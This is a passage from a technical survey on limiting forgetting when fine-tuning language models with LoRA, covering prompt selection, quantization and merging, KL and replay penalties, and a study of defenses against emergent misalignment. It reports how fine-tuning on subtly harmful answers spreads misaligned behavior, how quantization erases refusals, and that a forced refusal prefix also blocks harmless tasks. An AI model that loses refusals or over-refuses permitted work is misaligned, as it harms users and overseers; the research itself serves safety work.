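- **L2P** keeps a shared pool of prompts, each with a key, and retrieves those whose keys best match the input.
- **DualPrompt** combines a general prompt for all tasks with a specific one for each task, attached at different layers.
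- **CODA-Prompt** replaces the choice with a weighted mix of prompt components, so that training can adjust the selection too.
- **Progressive Prompts**, a method for language models, trains a new prompt for each task and adds it to the frozen earlier ones. It has to be told which task an input belongs to.

Zheng and colleagues compared the first three, but not Progressive Prompts, with LoRA on sequences of image tasks. The table gives accuracy over all tasks at the end of each sequence.

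| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 83.0 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 40.0 |
| L2P | 83.2 | 70.3 | 71.3 | 42.9 |
| DualPrompt | 81.5 | 68.3 | 68.2 | 45.5 |
| CODA-Prompt | 86.3 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 45.4 |
| EWC-LoRA | 87.9 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |

EWC-LoRA outscored the prompt methods on three of the four datasets, while CODA-Prompt scored higher on ImageNet-R. Small differences between these methods mean little, because their scores depend heavily on the setup. Bui and colleagues also split ImageNet-R into ten tasks, but their L2P run scored only 61.6%. Their DualPrompt run scored 86.5% on CIFAR-100, five points more than in the table.

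In the CIFAR-100 runs by Bui and colleagues, forgetting was 7.4 points for L2P, 5.2 for DualPrompt and 5.1 for CODA-Prompt, even though the last two freeze each task's own prompts once that task ends. Some of this loss can come from parts that keep training, such as the classifier, and the rest can come from choosing the wrong prompt. Suppose the right prompt gives 90% accuracy on an old task and a wrong one gives 40%. If the model picks the right prompt 98% of the time, accuracy is 89%. Each new task adds another prompt the model could pick by mistake. If it picks the right one only 80% of the time, accuracy drops to 80%, even though the old prompt hasn't changed.

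Jang and colleagues' results suggest how much selection errors can lower accuracy. MoE-Adapters, which chooses among small adapters instead of prompts, averaged 85.0% over the learned tasks when given the task each image came from, and 66.9% without that information. Jang and colleagues' own method fell only from 88.3% to 86.6%. Without the task information, the model must also choose among the categories of all tasks at once, so selection errors explain only part of each drop.

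Choosing the wrong module can also cancel the benefit of training. *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories* (2026) stores trained modules and retrieves them for new math problems. With LoRA modules, Qwen scored 50% on one competition and 10% on another, the same as without them, because the modules it retrieved most were unhelpful.

Matching by similarity can also disrupt behavior from before fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues point out that the rule always picks the closest prompt, even when the input resembles none of the training tasks. Such inputs should get no prompt, so the rule needs a similarity threshold below which the original model answers alone.

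For a single fine-tune, the only decision is when to attach the prefix. The bank could attach it only to questions about loans and use the original model for every other request. The same works with an unmerged LoRA adapter. But a request for help with faking payslips for a loan application looks like a loan question, so it would reach the tuned model. Replay or an output penalty is therefore still needed to preserve refusals close to the new task. It is also best to decide once per conversation, because switching later means recomputing the stored keys and values of all the earlier text.

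### Refusals with a trained prefix

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a prefix on harmless data and measured the effect on refusals. Research on fine-tuning and safety mostly concerns changes to the model's weights.

Indirect evidence suggests that a few token positions can have a large effect. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model that refused less after fine-tuning on agent tasks. Starting each reply with "I can't" made it refuse every harmful task in one benchmark, but also many harmless ones. The evidence is indirect because these were ordinary words at the start of the reply, whereas prefix tuning trains vectors placed before the prompt. But a trained prefix can do anything that ordinary words in the same place can do, and more, so there is little reason to assume that it leaves refusals unchanged.

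Running the refusal tests with and without the prefix would show whether the prefix weakens refusals in a given model. If refusals fail only on short prompts, the prefix is probably receiving too much attention, and a shorter prefix is worth trying before a stronger penalty.

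## Quantized base models and merged adapters

QLoRA can change a model's behavior through rounding as well as training. It rounds the base weights to 4 bits before fine-tuning starts, and merging the adapter into 4-bit weights rounds them again. Either step can remove behavior that a penalty or a replay set would have preserved.

### Which model should be the reference?

Let $W_0$ be the original 16-bit weights and $W_q$ their 4-bit version. Switching off a QLoRA adapter gives the model with weights $W_q$, not $W_0$. A KL penalty toward that model also preserves any damage done by rounding the weights to 4 bits.

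Quantization can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested six models of up to 7 billion parameters in several compressed formats. Eleven of the checkpoints used AWQ or GPTQ, which use sample text to limit the harm from 4-bit rounding. In seven of those eleven, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved. In a third format, Q4_K_M, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points. None of these formats is NormalFloat, which QLoRA uses, so the loss may differ there. It is still worth running the whole retention suite on the 4-bit model before training.

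In every quantized model that Kadadekar probed, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original direction, so comparing activations would not have revealed the problem.

If the 4-bit model fails the test suite, the 16-bit model is the better teacher. For a model with 8 billion parameters, keeping the teacher in memory adds about 16 gigabytes to the 4 or 5 that the 4-bit weights need. Saving the teacher's probabilities or replay answers before training avoids this extra memory use.

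With a 16-bit teacher, the KL penalty is no longer zero at the start, so the adapter begins by correcting rounding errors, which takes up some of its capacity. A small adapter cannot correct much of $E$. If the errors of a 4096 × 4096 matrix behave like random noise, the best rank-16 correction removes only about 1.5% of their squared size. The adapter can correct a larger share of the resulting error in the anchor outputs, which depend on fewer directions. Training on the new task can also correct rounding errors wherever doing so lowers the new loss.

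LoftQ, a method for initializing adapters on quantized models, corrects the quantization error $E$ before training by choosing starting values $B_0$ and $A_0$ whose product approximates it. Switching the adapter off also removes this correction, so the reference model should be either the 16-bit model or the 4-bit model with its starting adapter attached. For the same reason, a weight penalty should apply to $BA - B_0A_0$.

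### Penalties and projections on rounded weights

Under QLoRA, gradients pass through the quantized weights $W_q$, so a Fisher estimate measures how much each weight matters to the quantized model. That is appropriate if the quantized model is the reference. But if quantization has turned refusals into harmful answers, an estimate based on outputs sampled from that model would measure which weights matter for the harmful answers. In that case, the estimate should come from the 16-bit model.

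A penalty toward the 16-bit weights would be

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j}F_{ij}\,(BA-E)_{ij}^2.$$

Penalizing the adapted model's distance from the original 16-bit weights requires storing the quantization error $E$, which has as many entries as the model, and a low-rank update cannot correct most of it. An output penalty with a 16-bit teacher is more practical because it needs to correct only the errors that affect behavior.

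The protected directions for a projection should come from the 4-bit model's activations, since those are the adapter's inputs. The projection then preserves the 4-bit model's behavior on those inputs, including any mistakes.

### What rounding does to a merged update

Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model takes three steps:

1. Expand each stored weight to higher precision by multiplying its 4-bit value by the scale of its block.
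2. Add the matching entry of $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$.
3. Choose a scale for each block again and round every weight to the nearest level.

NVFP4 and MXFP4, two recent 4-bit formats, store each weight as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign, times the block's scale. Suppose the scale is 0.02 and stays the same after the merge. For a weight stored as 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, the next level up is 3 × 0.02 = 0.06, and the midpoint is 0.05. An update of 0.009 gives 0.049, which rounds back to 0.04, so the update disappears. An update of 0.011 gives 0.051, which rounds up to 0.06, so the weight moves by 0.02, nearly twice the trained update.

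The quantization levels are unevenly spaced, so the result also depends on the size of the original weight. An update of 0.009 would move a weight from 0 to 0.01, but an update to a weight at 0.08 would have to exceed 0.02 to change it at all. Whether an update survives rounding therefore has little to do with how much it mattered for the task.

Real updates can be far below these thresholds. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) merged a small LoRA update into the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. In the 16-bit version, the surviving change was 34% of the update's size. In a version that mixes 16-, 8- and 4-bit weights, it was 7%, and the 4-bit weights did not change at all. The surviving 16-bit change had a cosine similarity of only about 0.26 with the learned update, so only about 9% of the update survived in its intended direction (0.34 × 0.26).

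This update was unusually small, about a ten-thousandth of the size of the weights it modified. Rounding erases less of a larger update, and the share kept in 16 bits rose from 7% after five training steps to 34% after 100. But every method that limits forgetting by keeping the update small, such as a low learning rate or a strong weight penalty, also makes the update easier for rounding to erase.

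Rounding can also undo a projection. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an update in the projected direction $(0.64, -0.48)$ did not change the output for the protected input $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the weights can only take values one unit apart, rounding turns this update into $(1, 0)$, which is the direction of the update from ordinary training, and the output for the protected input changes again.

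### How much accuracy a merge can cost

*Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on models whose weights were already in 4 bits. The table shows accuracy on Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories. The last column shows results with plain rounding to the nearest level.

| Model and format | Before training | Adapter attached | Adapter merged |
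|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, NVFP4 | 49.2 | 93.0 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, NVFP4 | 69.6 | 92.8 | 69.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B, MXFP4 | 73.9 | 91.7 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MXFP4 | 60.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 |

The merge erased most or all of what the NVFP4 models had learned in fine-tuning. Their original weights already lay exactly on 4-bit levels, and the updates were small, so the nearest available weights were usually the original ones. A quantizer that finds closer matches can therefore erase more of the learning. When Li and colleagues chose scales to minimize the error in the weights, gpt-oss-120B's accuracy fell to 74.4%, close to its level before training.

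Plain rounding worked better on gpt-oss-120B because of how it picked the scales. The update changed the scale of 30.2% of the blocks, which changed how the weights inside them were rounded. On one classification task, merging only those blocks kept 83.3% of the accuracy gain, while merging only the other blocks kept 0.6%. The result depends on a detail of the rounding rule, so it doesn't justify assuming that MXFP4 merges are safe.

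GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, kept about 94% of the gain on Llama-3.1-8B. But GPTQ checkpoints were among those that lost refusals in Kadadekar's tests. A merge that keeps the new skill can still damage old behavior, so it makes sense to include refusals and other old behavior in the sample text GPTQ uses.

### Ways to avoid the loss

Leaving the adapter unmerged avoids the rounding, but in one test by Li and colleagues, it increased the time to read the prompt by 5.6% and the time to generate text by 24%.

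Merging into 16-bit weights usually loses much less than merging into 4 bits, but the result depends on which 16-bit weights are used. Adding $BA$ to the dequantized $W_q$ closely reproduces the trained model. Adding it to $W_0$ removes the base model's rounding errors, which may help, but the adapter may contain corrections for those errors. This second merged model differs from the one that was trained and tested, so it needs its own retention test.

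If the final model has to be in 4 bits, training can take the rounding into account. Sandha and colleagues round $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to the release format at every training step and compute the loss with the rounded weights. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the backward pass ignores it. This trains the part of the update that survives rounding to reduce the loss, but doesn't increase the share that survives. They also penalize drift from the model with the adapter off, using the model's reasoning text. The 16-bit model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, rose from 60.7% to 69.1%, and general skills held up. An ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the same data lost most of its gain after merging.

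In Li and colleagues' tests, training with rounded weights kept the accuracy lost in merging to 0.2 points or less. Their method, Scale-QLoRA, trains only the block scales and leaves the 4-bit values unchanged, so merging is exact. *QA-LoRA* (2023) had already achieved an exact merge by storing the update in the quantizer's zero-points, the offsets that some integer formats add to each block. NVFP4 and MXFP4 have no such offsets.

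### Testing the model that users will run

A retention test run with the adapter attached does not measure retention in the merged model. If rounding during the merge erases the whole update, the model regains its old behavior and its retention score improves, but it loses the new skill. Losing only part of the update can be worse, because the lost part may be what protected the old behavior. For example, replay may teach the adapter many small corrections that preserve refusals, while the new task produces a few large changes. Rounding could then remove the small corrections and keep the large changes they were offsetting.

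Developers can find where a loss occurred by running the same tests on the 16-bit original, the 4-bit base, the model with its adapter attached and the final merged model. If the refusal rates are, in that order, 98%, 90%, 89% and 80%, quantizing the base lowered the rate by 8 points, training by 1 and merging by 9. A stronger KL penalty during training would address only the 1-point loss.

Quantization can also undo earlier training that changed the weights only slightly. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that quantized models recovered up to 83% of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. Anyone who quantizes a model after removing private data should therefore test for that data again.

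*Q-realign* (2026) uses the quantization step to restore safety lost in fine-tuning, and reports that the model keeps its new skill. The repaired model still needs testing on the full suite, because a repair aimed at refusals may affect other behavior.

### Merging after every task

Rounding after each merge can erase the updates from repeated fine-tuning. Suppose ten fine-tunes each add 0.004 to the weight stored at 0.04 in the earlier example. If each merge rounds back to 4 bits with the same scale, the weight stays at 0.04. If each update is merged into a 16-bit master copy instead, the weight reaches 0.08, two levels higher. It is therefore better to merge into the master copy and make a new 4-bit version from it for each fine-tune.

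If each new fine-tune uses the latest merged model as its reference, a KL penalty preserves all the forgetting from earlier rounds. For behavior that must never change, such as refusals, the reference should remain the original model. Skills learned along the way should use whichever model performed best on them.

Another approach merges each new adapter into a single running adapter and leaves the base model unchanged. One such method is SLAO, from *Merge before Forget* (Qiao and Mahdavi, 2025), which uses the same amount of memory however many tasks there are. SLAO initializes each new adapter from orthogonal directions extracted from the previous one. After training, it merges the new $A$ and $B$ into the running ones separately, with a scale that depends on how many tasks came before. It treats the two factors differently because, in adapters trained separately on 15 tasks, the $A$ matrices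 were much more alike than the $B$ matrices. Another advantage on a quantized base is that the merged adapter can stay in 16 bits.

How much weight should each adapter get? Xu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *A Margin Perspective on LoRA*, answer this for a linear classifier whose old and new inputs are orthogonal. The margin is the gap between the score of the correct category and that of its closest rival. Dividing it by the size of the weights gives the normalized margin. If the original weights have size $\rho$ and the adapter has size $\Theta$, fine-tuning multiplies the normalized margin on old data by

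$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2+\Theta^2}}.$$

With $\rho = 10$ and $\Theta = 5$, the factor is 0.89. Xu and colleagues define this reduction as forgetting, but in their setting the adapter has no effect on old inputs, so every prediction on them stays the same. The margin shrinks relative to the weights, but accuracy does not fall. The formula also leaves out the overlap between tasks that causes forgetting in real models.

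For merging, their analysis sets each adapter's weight to the original model's margin on old data divided by the adapter's margin on its own task. If the original margin is 2 and two adapters have margins of 4 and 1, their weights are 0.5 and 2, so the less confident adapter has more influence. Across six image and text benchmarks, a practical version of this rule kept on average 93.32% of the separately tuned models' accuracy. Five other merging rules kept 92.87% to 93.15%, so the choice of rule made little difference. All the methods lost far more accuracy on one image benchmark, TerraIncognita, where none kept more than 66%.

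### Moving part of the way back

Merging can also combine a tuned model with its own reference. Weight interpolation uses

$$\theta_s = \theta_{ref} + s\,(\theta_{tuned}-\theta_{ref}),$$

where $s = 0$ gives the reference model and $s = 1$ the tuned one. With LoRA, this just means multiplying $BA$ by $s$. Each value of $s$ requires a new test but no new training, so this is a cheap way to trace the trade-off between learning and forgetting.

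Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, tested interpolation on Qwen3-1.7B. They collected 1,533 math problems that the model had failed in all 16 attempts and trained the model on a stronger model's solutions. They tried nine learning rates and used three math competitions to measure the model's existing abilities. Neither supervised training nor on-policy self-distillation beat the original model without interpolation. Interpolation improved both methods and removed self-distillation's advantage over supervised training.

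Their full method, grafting, learns the update on an earlier version of the model. For Qwen, they fine-tuned the base model from before chat training, then added a scaled copy of the weight change to the chat model. They reason that chat training makes a model more likely to use the weights behind its existing skills for new data, so an update learned on the earlier model should disturb those skills less. Grafting gave the best combination of new and old math performance on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. It also trained about ten times as fast as self-distillation on the 8-billion-parameter model, because it did not have to generate answers.

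In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues taught the smaller model 1,125 facts about an invented world. With supervised training, the model learned the facts but got worse at the math it already knew. Self-distillation preserved its math skills almost perfectly, but the model learned fewer facts. Grafting did well on both after they removed the entries of the update that would add most to an EWC penalty. Removing the top 1% was enough. When they used a more detailed Fisher estimate that includes some interactions between weights, they needed to remove only 0.1% of directions. With that version, the model answered 99.5% of the questions about the new facts and scored 39.0% on the old math tests.

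The old tests in both experiments were math competitions, and the training data always included math solutions. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether interpolation or grafting preserves refusals or output formats.

An adapter trained on a base model will fit the chat model if their weight matrices have the same shapes. But with QLoRA, the two models have different rounding errors, so corrections learned on one may not suit the other. Removing individual entries from $BA$ also destroys its low rank, so the result no longer fits in the original adapter. Scaling has neither problem, but it can shrink an update so much that rounding removes it. At $s = 0.8$, the update of 0.011 that moved a weight a full step becomes 0.0088 and disappears. If the final model will be in 4 bits, finding the best $s$ requires testing the merged model.

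## Direct comparisons of weight, activation and output constraints

Few experiments compare constraints on weights, activations and outputs under the same conditions. In some, researchers measure many finished models to see which kind of change best predicts forgetting. In others, they add a constraint during training and measure how much forgetting it prevents. The two approaches produce different rankings. KL divergence was the best predictor in the broadest comparison, but a KL penalty completely prevented a model from learning one new task.

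### Which kind of change predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared predictors of forgetting on a small image task. They trained a three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell odd digits from even ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so there were many ways to get every answer right. They used reinforcement learning and several kinds of supervised training, with a range of learning rates, and collected about 500 models and intermediate checkpoints per method. For each, they measured the loss of accuracy on clothing and several kinds of change from the original network.

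The table gives R², the share of the variation in forgetting that a quadratic curve fitted to each measurement explains.

| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task's inputs | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task's inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
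| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |
| L2 distance between activations | 0.55 |

KL predicted forgetting surprisingly well, given that the researchers measured it on digits and the old task involved clothing. Fisher-weighted weight change predicted forgetting much less well, even though the Fisher values came from the old task. It approximates KL on old inputs only near the original weights, so some of these networks may have moved too far for the approximation to hold.

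To test whether KL divergence affects forgetting or only correlates with it, Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the training labels. For each digit, they calculated the distribution over correct labels that was closest in KL to the network's original output. Supervised training on labels drawn from that distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had caused less than ordinary supervised training. They also found that a network trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned network had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as the network it learned from. The choice of target therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

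Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights, which might have explained why it causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the small share to 16-bit rounding, which erased the smallest updates. With 32-bit numbers, the models performed equally well and the changes were no longer sparse.

They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, and measured retention on six older benchmarks. KL divergence had an R² of 0.71 in these experiments. The weight updates had full rank, so this evidence does not come from LoRA.

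Activations were more informative in the language models when the researchers compared the relative positions of each model's activations for a set of random Wikipedia paragraphs. On this measure, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised training that reached similar accuracy on the new task. Raw distance can overstate the damage because it includes any uniform shift in the activations, which leaves their relative positions unchanged.

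### How well the KL result holds up

For models trained on news-style or biomedical documents, Padmanabhan and colleagues measured KL divergence per token on the training documents and correlated it with the loss of older skills.

| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
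| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

Three of the eight correlations are negative, meaning that models with a larger KL divergence tended to forget less. But each correlation comes from only six models, and with so few, two unrelated quantities would produce a correlation beyond ±0.81 about 5% of the time. None of these results differs reliably from zero, so they neither confirm nor refute the relationship.

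The different setting could also weaken the correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, and the two groups differed greatly in both KL and forgetting. A large gap between two groups can produce a high R² even if KL predicts little within either group. The document-trained models had no reinforcement-learning group to create such a gap.

For language models, then, KL on new-task inputs is a useful warning sign but can't replace retention tests.

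In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct supervised training on science questions, then trained the resulting model further with reinforcement learning. The final model retained more of its earlier skills than the supervised model, even though its outputs on the old benchmarks had a larger KL divergence from the original model's. This is possible because a model can change its wording a lot and still give correct answers.

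Reinforcement learning may preserve more of the model's internal mechanisms than supervised training alone. Researchers swapped attention head activations between altered versions of a question to look for a small set of heads that controlled the model's chemistry answers. After reinforcement learning, 68% of the heads selected in the original model were still in the set, compared with 52% after supervised training alone.

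Each set contained about half of all the heads, so random sets of the same sizes would overlap with the original by about 51% and 46%. The overlap after supervised training is therefore barely above chance. Because chemistry was also part of the new task, the result is only indirect evidence about what happened to the mechanisms behind older skills.

### Five kinds of defense against emergent misalignment

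Kaczér and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence comparing constraints during LoRA training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets of subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine and security. They wanted to keep harmful behavior from spreading to unrelated questions while still letting the model learn from its training data. This spread may occur because the model forgets earlier safety training, but the model may also be acquiring a new trait.

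They used a rank-32 adapter on every linear layer and trained it for one epoch. Their version of LoRA multiplies $BA$ by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$, which is about 11 here, whereas the usual $\alpha/r$ would be 2. They tested five kinds of defense:

- a KL penalty on the training data, with a strength of 0.1;
- LDIFS, the penalty on the distance between activations;
- preventive steering with an "evil" persona vector;
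- inoculation prompting, which tells the model to be evil in the system prompt during training, so that harmful answers fit the prompt and put less pressure on its default behavior;
- replay of ordinary instruction data, equal to 5% of the new data, with several ways of choosing or answering the examples.

To measure the spread, they asked each model eight open-ended questions in three formats. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it was coherent, so a model that produces nonsense can look safe. With the weakest persona vector on the code data, for example, only 0.7% of answers were misaligned, but 55% were incoherent.

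The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the unrelated questions after training on each dataset. The last two columns are averages over the four datasets. "Learned" is the percentage of misaligned answers to new questions on the training subject, which shows how well the model learned from the data.

| Defense | Code | Legal | Medical | Security | Incoherent | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
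| Before training | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| None | 4.01 | 25.29 | 19.75 | 26.25 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| LDIFS | 3.64 | 26.75 | 20.21 | 24.42 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| KL penalty | 0.38 | 2.21 | 1.58 | 2.04 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Persona vector | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 1.75 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.92 | 16.46 | 9.75 | 17.88 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| Random replay | 0.58 | 2.33 | 4.42 | 1.38 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
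| Replay with the model's own answers | 0.79 | 2.54 | 4.50 | 1.63 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| Selected replay | 0.30 | 0.79 | 1.48 | 1.26 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

LDIFS had almost no effect. The KL penalty, the persona vector and selected replay each removed at least 90% of the misaligned answers on every dataset, but only selected replay did so without reducing learning. The KL penalty kept the answers most coherent, partly because it kept the model close to its original behavior on everything, including the new task.

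Small differences in the table mean little because each score comes from one run. A second KL run on the legal data with the same listed settings gave 2.96% instead of 2.21%, a larger difference than the 0.21 points between the persona vector and selected replay on that dataset. For the model's own answers, the table uses the 5% run, whereas the paper's main table appears to use the 20% run.

The defenses are easier to compare at settings where the model learned equally well. On the medical data, the model reached 52.5% on the training subject with a KL strength of 0.03, and 10.3% of its answers elsewhere were misaligned. With a weak persona vector, it reached 52.6% and 2.5% of its answers elsewhere were misaligned. With selected replay, the figures were 52.4% and 1.5%. The persona vector's advantage over KL depends on the data, though. On the legal data, when both methods held learning to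 about 9%, the share of misaligned answers elsewhere was 3.0% with KL and 3.4% with the persona vector.

The ranking also changed with model size. For Qwen2.5-32B, the average percentage of misaligned answers was 30.3% without a defense, 0.6% with the persona vector, 2.8% with KL and 4.5% with selected replay. Raising selected replay from 5% to 20% lowered the average to 0.8%, so the larger model needed more replay for similar protection. Inoculation prompting worked much better than on the smaller model, with an average of 4.5%.

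After training on safe answers to the same kinds of questions, the 7B model gave misaligned answers at most 1.3% of the time. These defenses therefore matter most when the training data may contain harmful examples. The experiment did not test whether the defenses preserve older skills such as math or output formats.

### Effects on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also trained on three harmless tasks: algebra with the meanings of the plus and times signs swapped, question answering in Faroese (a language with about 70,000 speakers), and school math problems. For the math problems, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs for the reinforcement-learning task and taken from single runs for the others.

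| Defense | Swapped signs | Faroese | Math with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| None | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| LDIFS | 29.4 | 39.5 | – |
| KL penalty | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Persona vector | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Random replay | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Selected replay | 36.1 | 40.3 | – |

With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the swapped signs, because the penalty protected ordinary arithmetic too strongly for the model to learn conflicting rules. It also failed on two harder versions, scoring 1% and 0%, while ordinary training reached 34% and 38%. When the signs kept their normal meanings, the penalty raised accuracy from 37.0% to 48.2%.

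The failure was more complete than a penalty strength of 0.1 would suggest. By the earlier calculation, forward KL at that strength still allows a probability of about 91% for a correct token to which the original model gave almost no probability. Reverse KL resists such changes more. A correct token with an original probability of one in a million would settle at about 69%, and an answer may need several such tokens in a row. Kaczér and colleagues did not try a weaker penalty on this task, so the result does not show that every KL penalty would prevent the model from learning it.

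The Faroese task was also new to the model, but KL did no harm there. The answers are passages from a supplied text, and copying a relevant passage is closer to what the original model already does than giving familiar symbols new meanings. The persona vector repeatably improved results on Faroese, averaging 48.9% over five runs compared with 40.7% for ordinary training. Nobody knows why steering with an "evil" vector helps a model learn Faroese, but it may reduce overfitting.

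In reinforcement learning, even the weakest persona vector left accuracy at 66.0%, about where it had started. A stronger KL penalty also hurt accuracy, which fell to 78.3% at a strength of 0.3 and to 61.3%, below the original score, at 1.0.

The same KL strength can have very different effects in different setups. Padmanabhan and colleagues also used 0.1, but trained all the weights on documents. For Qwen2.5-7B on the news data, the penalty barely reduced learning (40.1%, against 40.9% without it), and instruction following still fell from 80.7% to 69.8%. The method of averaging over tokens, the learning rate and the number of trainable weights can all change how strongly a penalty acts, so a strength from one paper is only a starting point for a sweep.

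### Selecting replay by its perplexity gap

Selected replay uses examples that a safe model predicts much better than a misaligned one. The comparison starts from a model's average loss $L$ on an answer: take the negative log-probability of each token, given the question and the earlier part of the answer, and average over all the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of this loss. Kaczér and colleagues average the loss over several models that have already become misaligned, giving $\bar L_{mis}$, and compare it with the loss of the safe model:

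$$s = \frac{\bar L_{mis} - L_{safe}}{L_{safe} + \varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the safe model has a loss of 0.5 on one answer and the misaligned models average 0.8. Without $\varepsilon$, the score is 0.6. If the losses on another answer are 2.0 and 2.3, the gap is the same but the score is only 0.15. The small constant $\varepsilon$ matters for short, predictable answers. If the losses are 0.02 and 0.05, the score without $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, and such answers would crowd out the rest. Setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lowers that score to 0.25, below the first answer's new score of 0.5.

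The misaligned models were always trained on datasets other than the one under test. In the test on code data, they were trained on the legal, medical and security data, and the selected examples still reduced misalignment. This matters because a company that offers fine-tuning cannot know in advance what its customers will upload.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, and including too many of them made the model's answers to ordinary questions incoherent. The final version therefore filters out answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the beginning. Without this filter, selection did no better than random replay at the 5% level. On the 7B model, an average of 2.2% of answers were misaligned with random replay, 2.3% with unfiltered selection, and 1.0% with filtered selection. On the 32B model, the rates were 5.2% with random replay and 11.3% with unfiltered selection.

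Selection became more useful as the amount of replay grew. With 20% replay on the 7B model, random examples left 1.2% of answers misaligned and made almost 30% incoherent, while selected examples left 0.5% misaligned and made 13% incoherent. Having the original model answer the replay prompts also limited incoherence to 14%, without requiring misaligned models, but it left more answers misaligned than selection did.

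The scoring adds little compute if many fine-tunes share it. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 candidate examples with three misaligned models takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tunes. Anyone training a single adapter would also need compute to produce the misaligned models.

The same idea might work for other kinds of forgetting. One could fine-tune once with plain LoRA, find old examples that the fine-tuned model predicts much worse than the original does, and replay those in a second run. None of these experiments tested this.

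### Four penalties on a retrieval model

The defenses study did not include a weight penalty. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* compared two weight penalties with an activation penalty and an output penalty on the same LoRA-tuned model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which is a search model rather than a chat model. Given a task, it searches 34,396 short instruction files ("skills") for those an AI agent will need. Most of the training tasks were synthetic, and the goal was to learn from them without getting worse at real tasks.

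The activation penalty kept the final skill embeddings near their original values. The output penalty used KL divergence to preserve the original ranking scores. The weight penalties were an L2 anchor and EWC, both applied to the adapter's factors. The table gives the average share of correct skills among the top ten results. The runs with penalties and the gentle run without one used rank-8 adapters on the attention layers only.

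| Training | Real tasks (21) | Synthetic tasks (2,414) | Other real tasks (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.9 | 53.4 | 85.0 |
| Aggressive LoRA, no penalty | 50.7 | 57.7 | 65.0 |
| Gentle LoRA, embedding anchor | 54.0 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Gentle LoRA, distillation | 54.0 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Gentle LoRA, EWC | 54.0 | 60.7 | 85.0 |
| Gentle LoRA, L2 anchor | 54.0 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
| Gentle LoRA, no penalty | 53.9 | 61.0 | 85.0 |

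In the paper's control run, gentle training without a penalty prevented forgetting as well as the four penalties did, which contradicts the paper's claim that the penalties were responsible. The aggressive run had twice the rank of the gentle one, adapted more layers and used a learning rate four times as high, and these differences are enough to explain the forgetting.

The two sets of real tasks are tiny, so the researchers also tested six general search benchmarks. Average recall was 59.1% before training, between 59.0% and 59.2% with each of the four penalties, and 55.0% after aggressive training at rank 16. These results confirm that gentle training preserved general search ability, but they can't separate the effect of the penalties from that of the training settings, because the researchers didn't include the gentle run without a penalty in this test.

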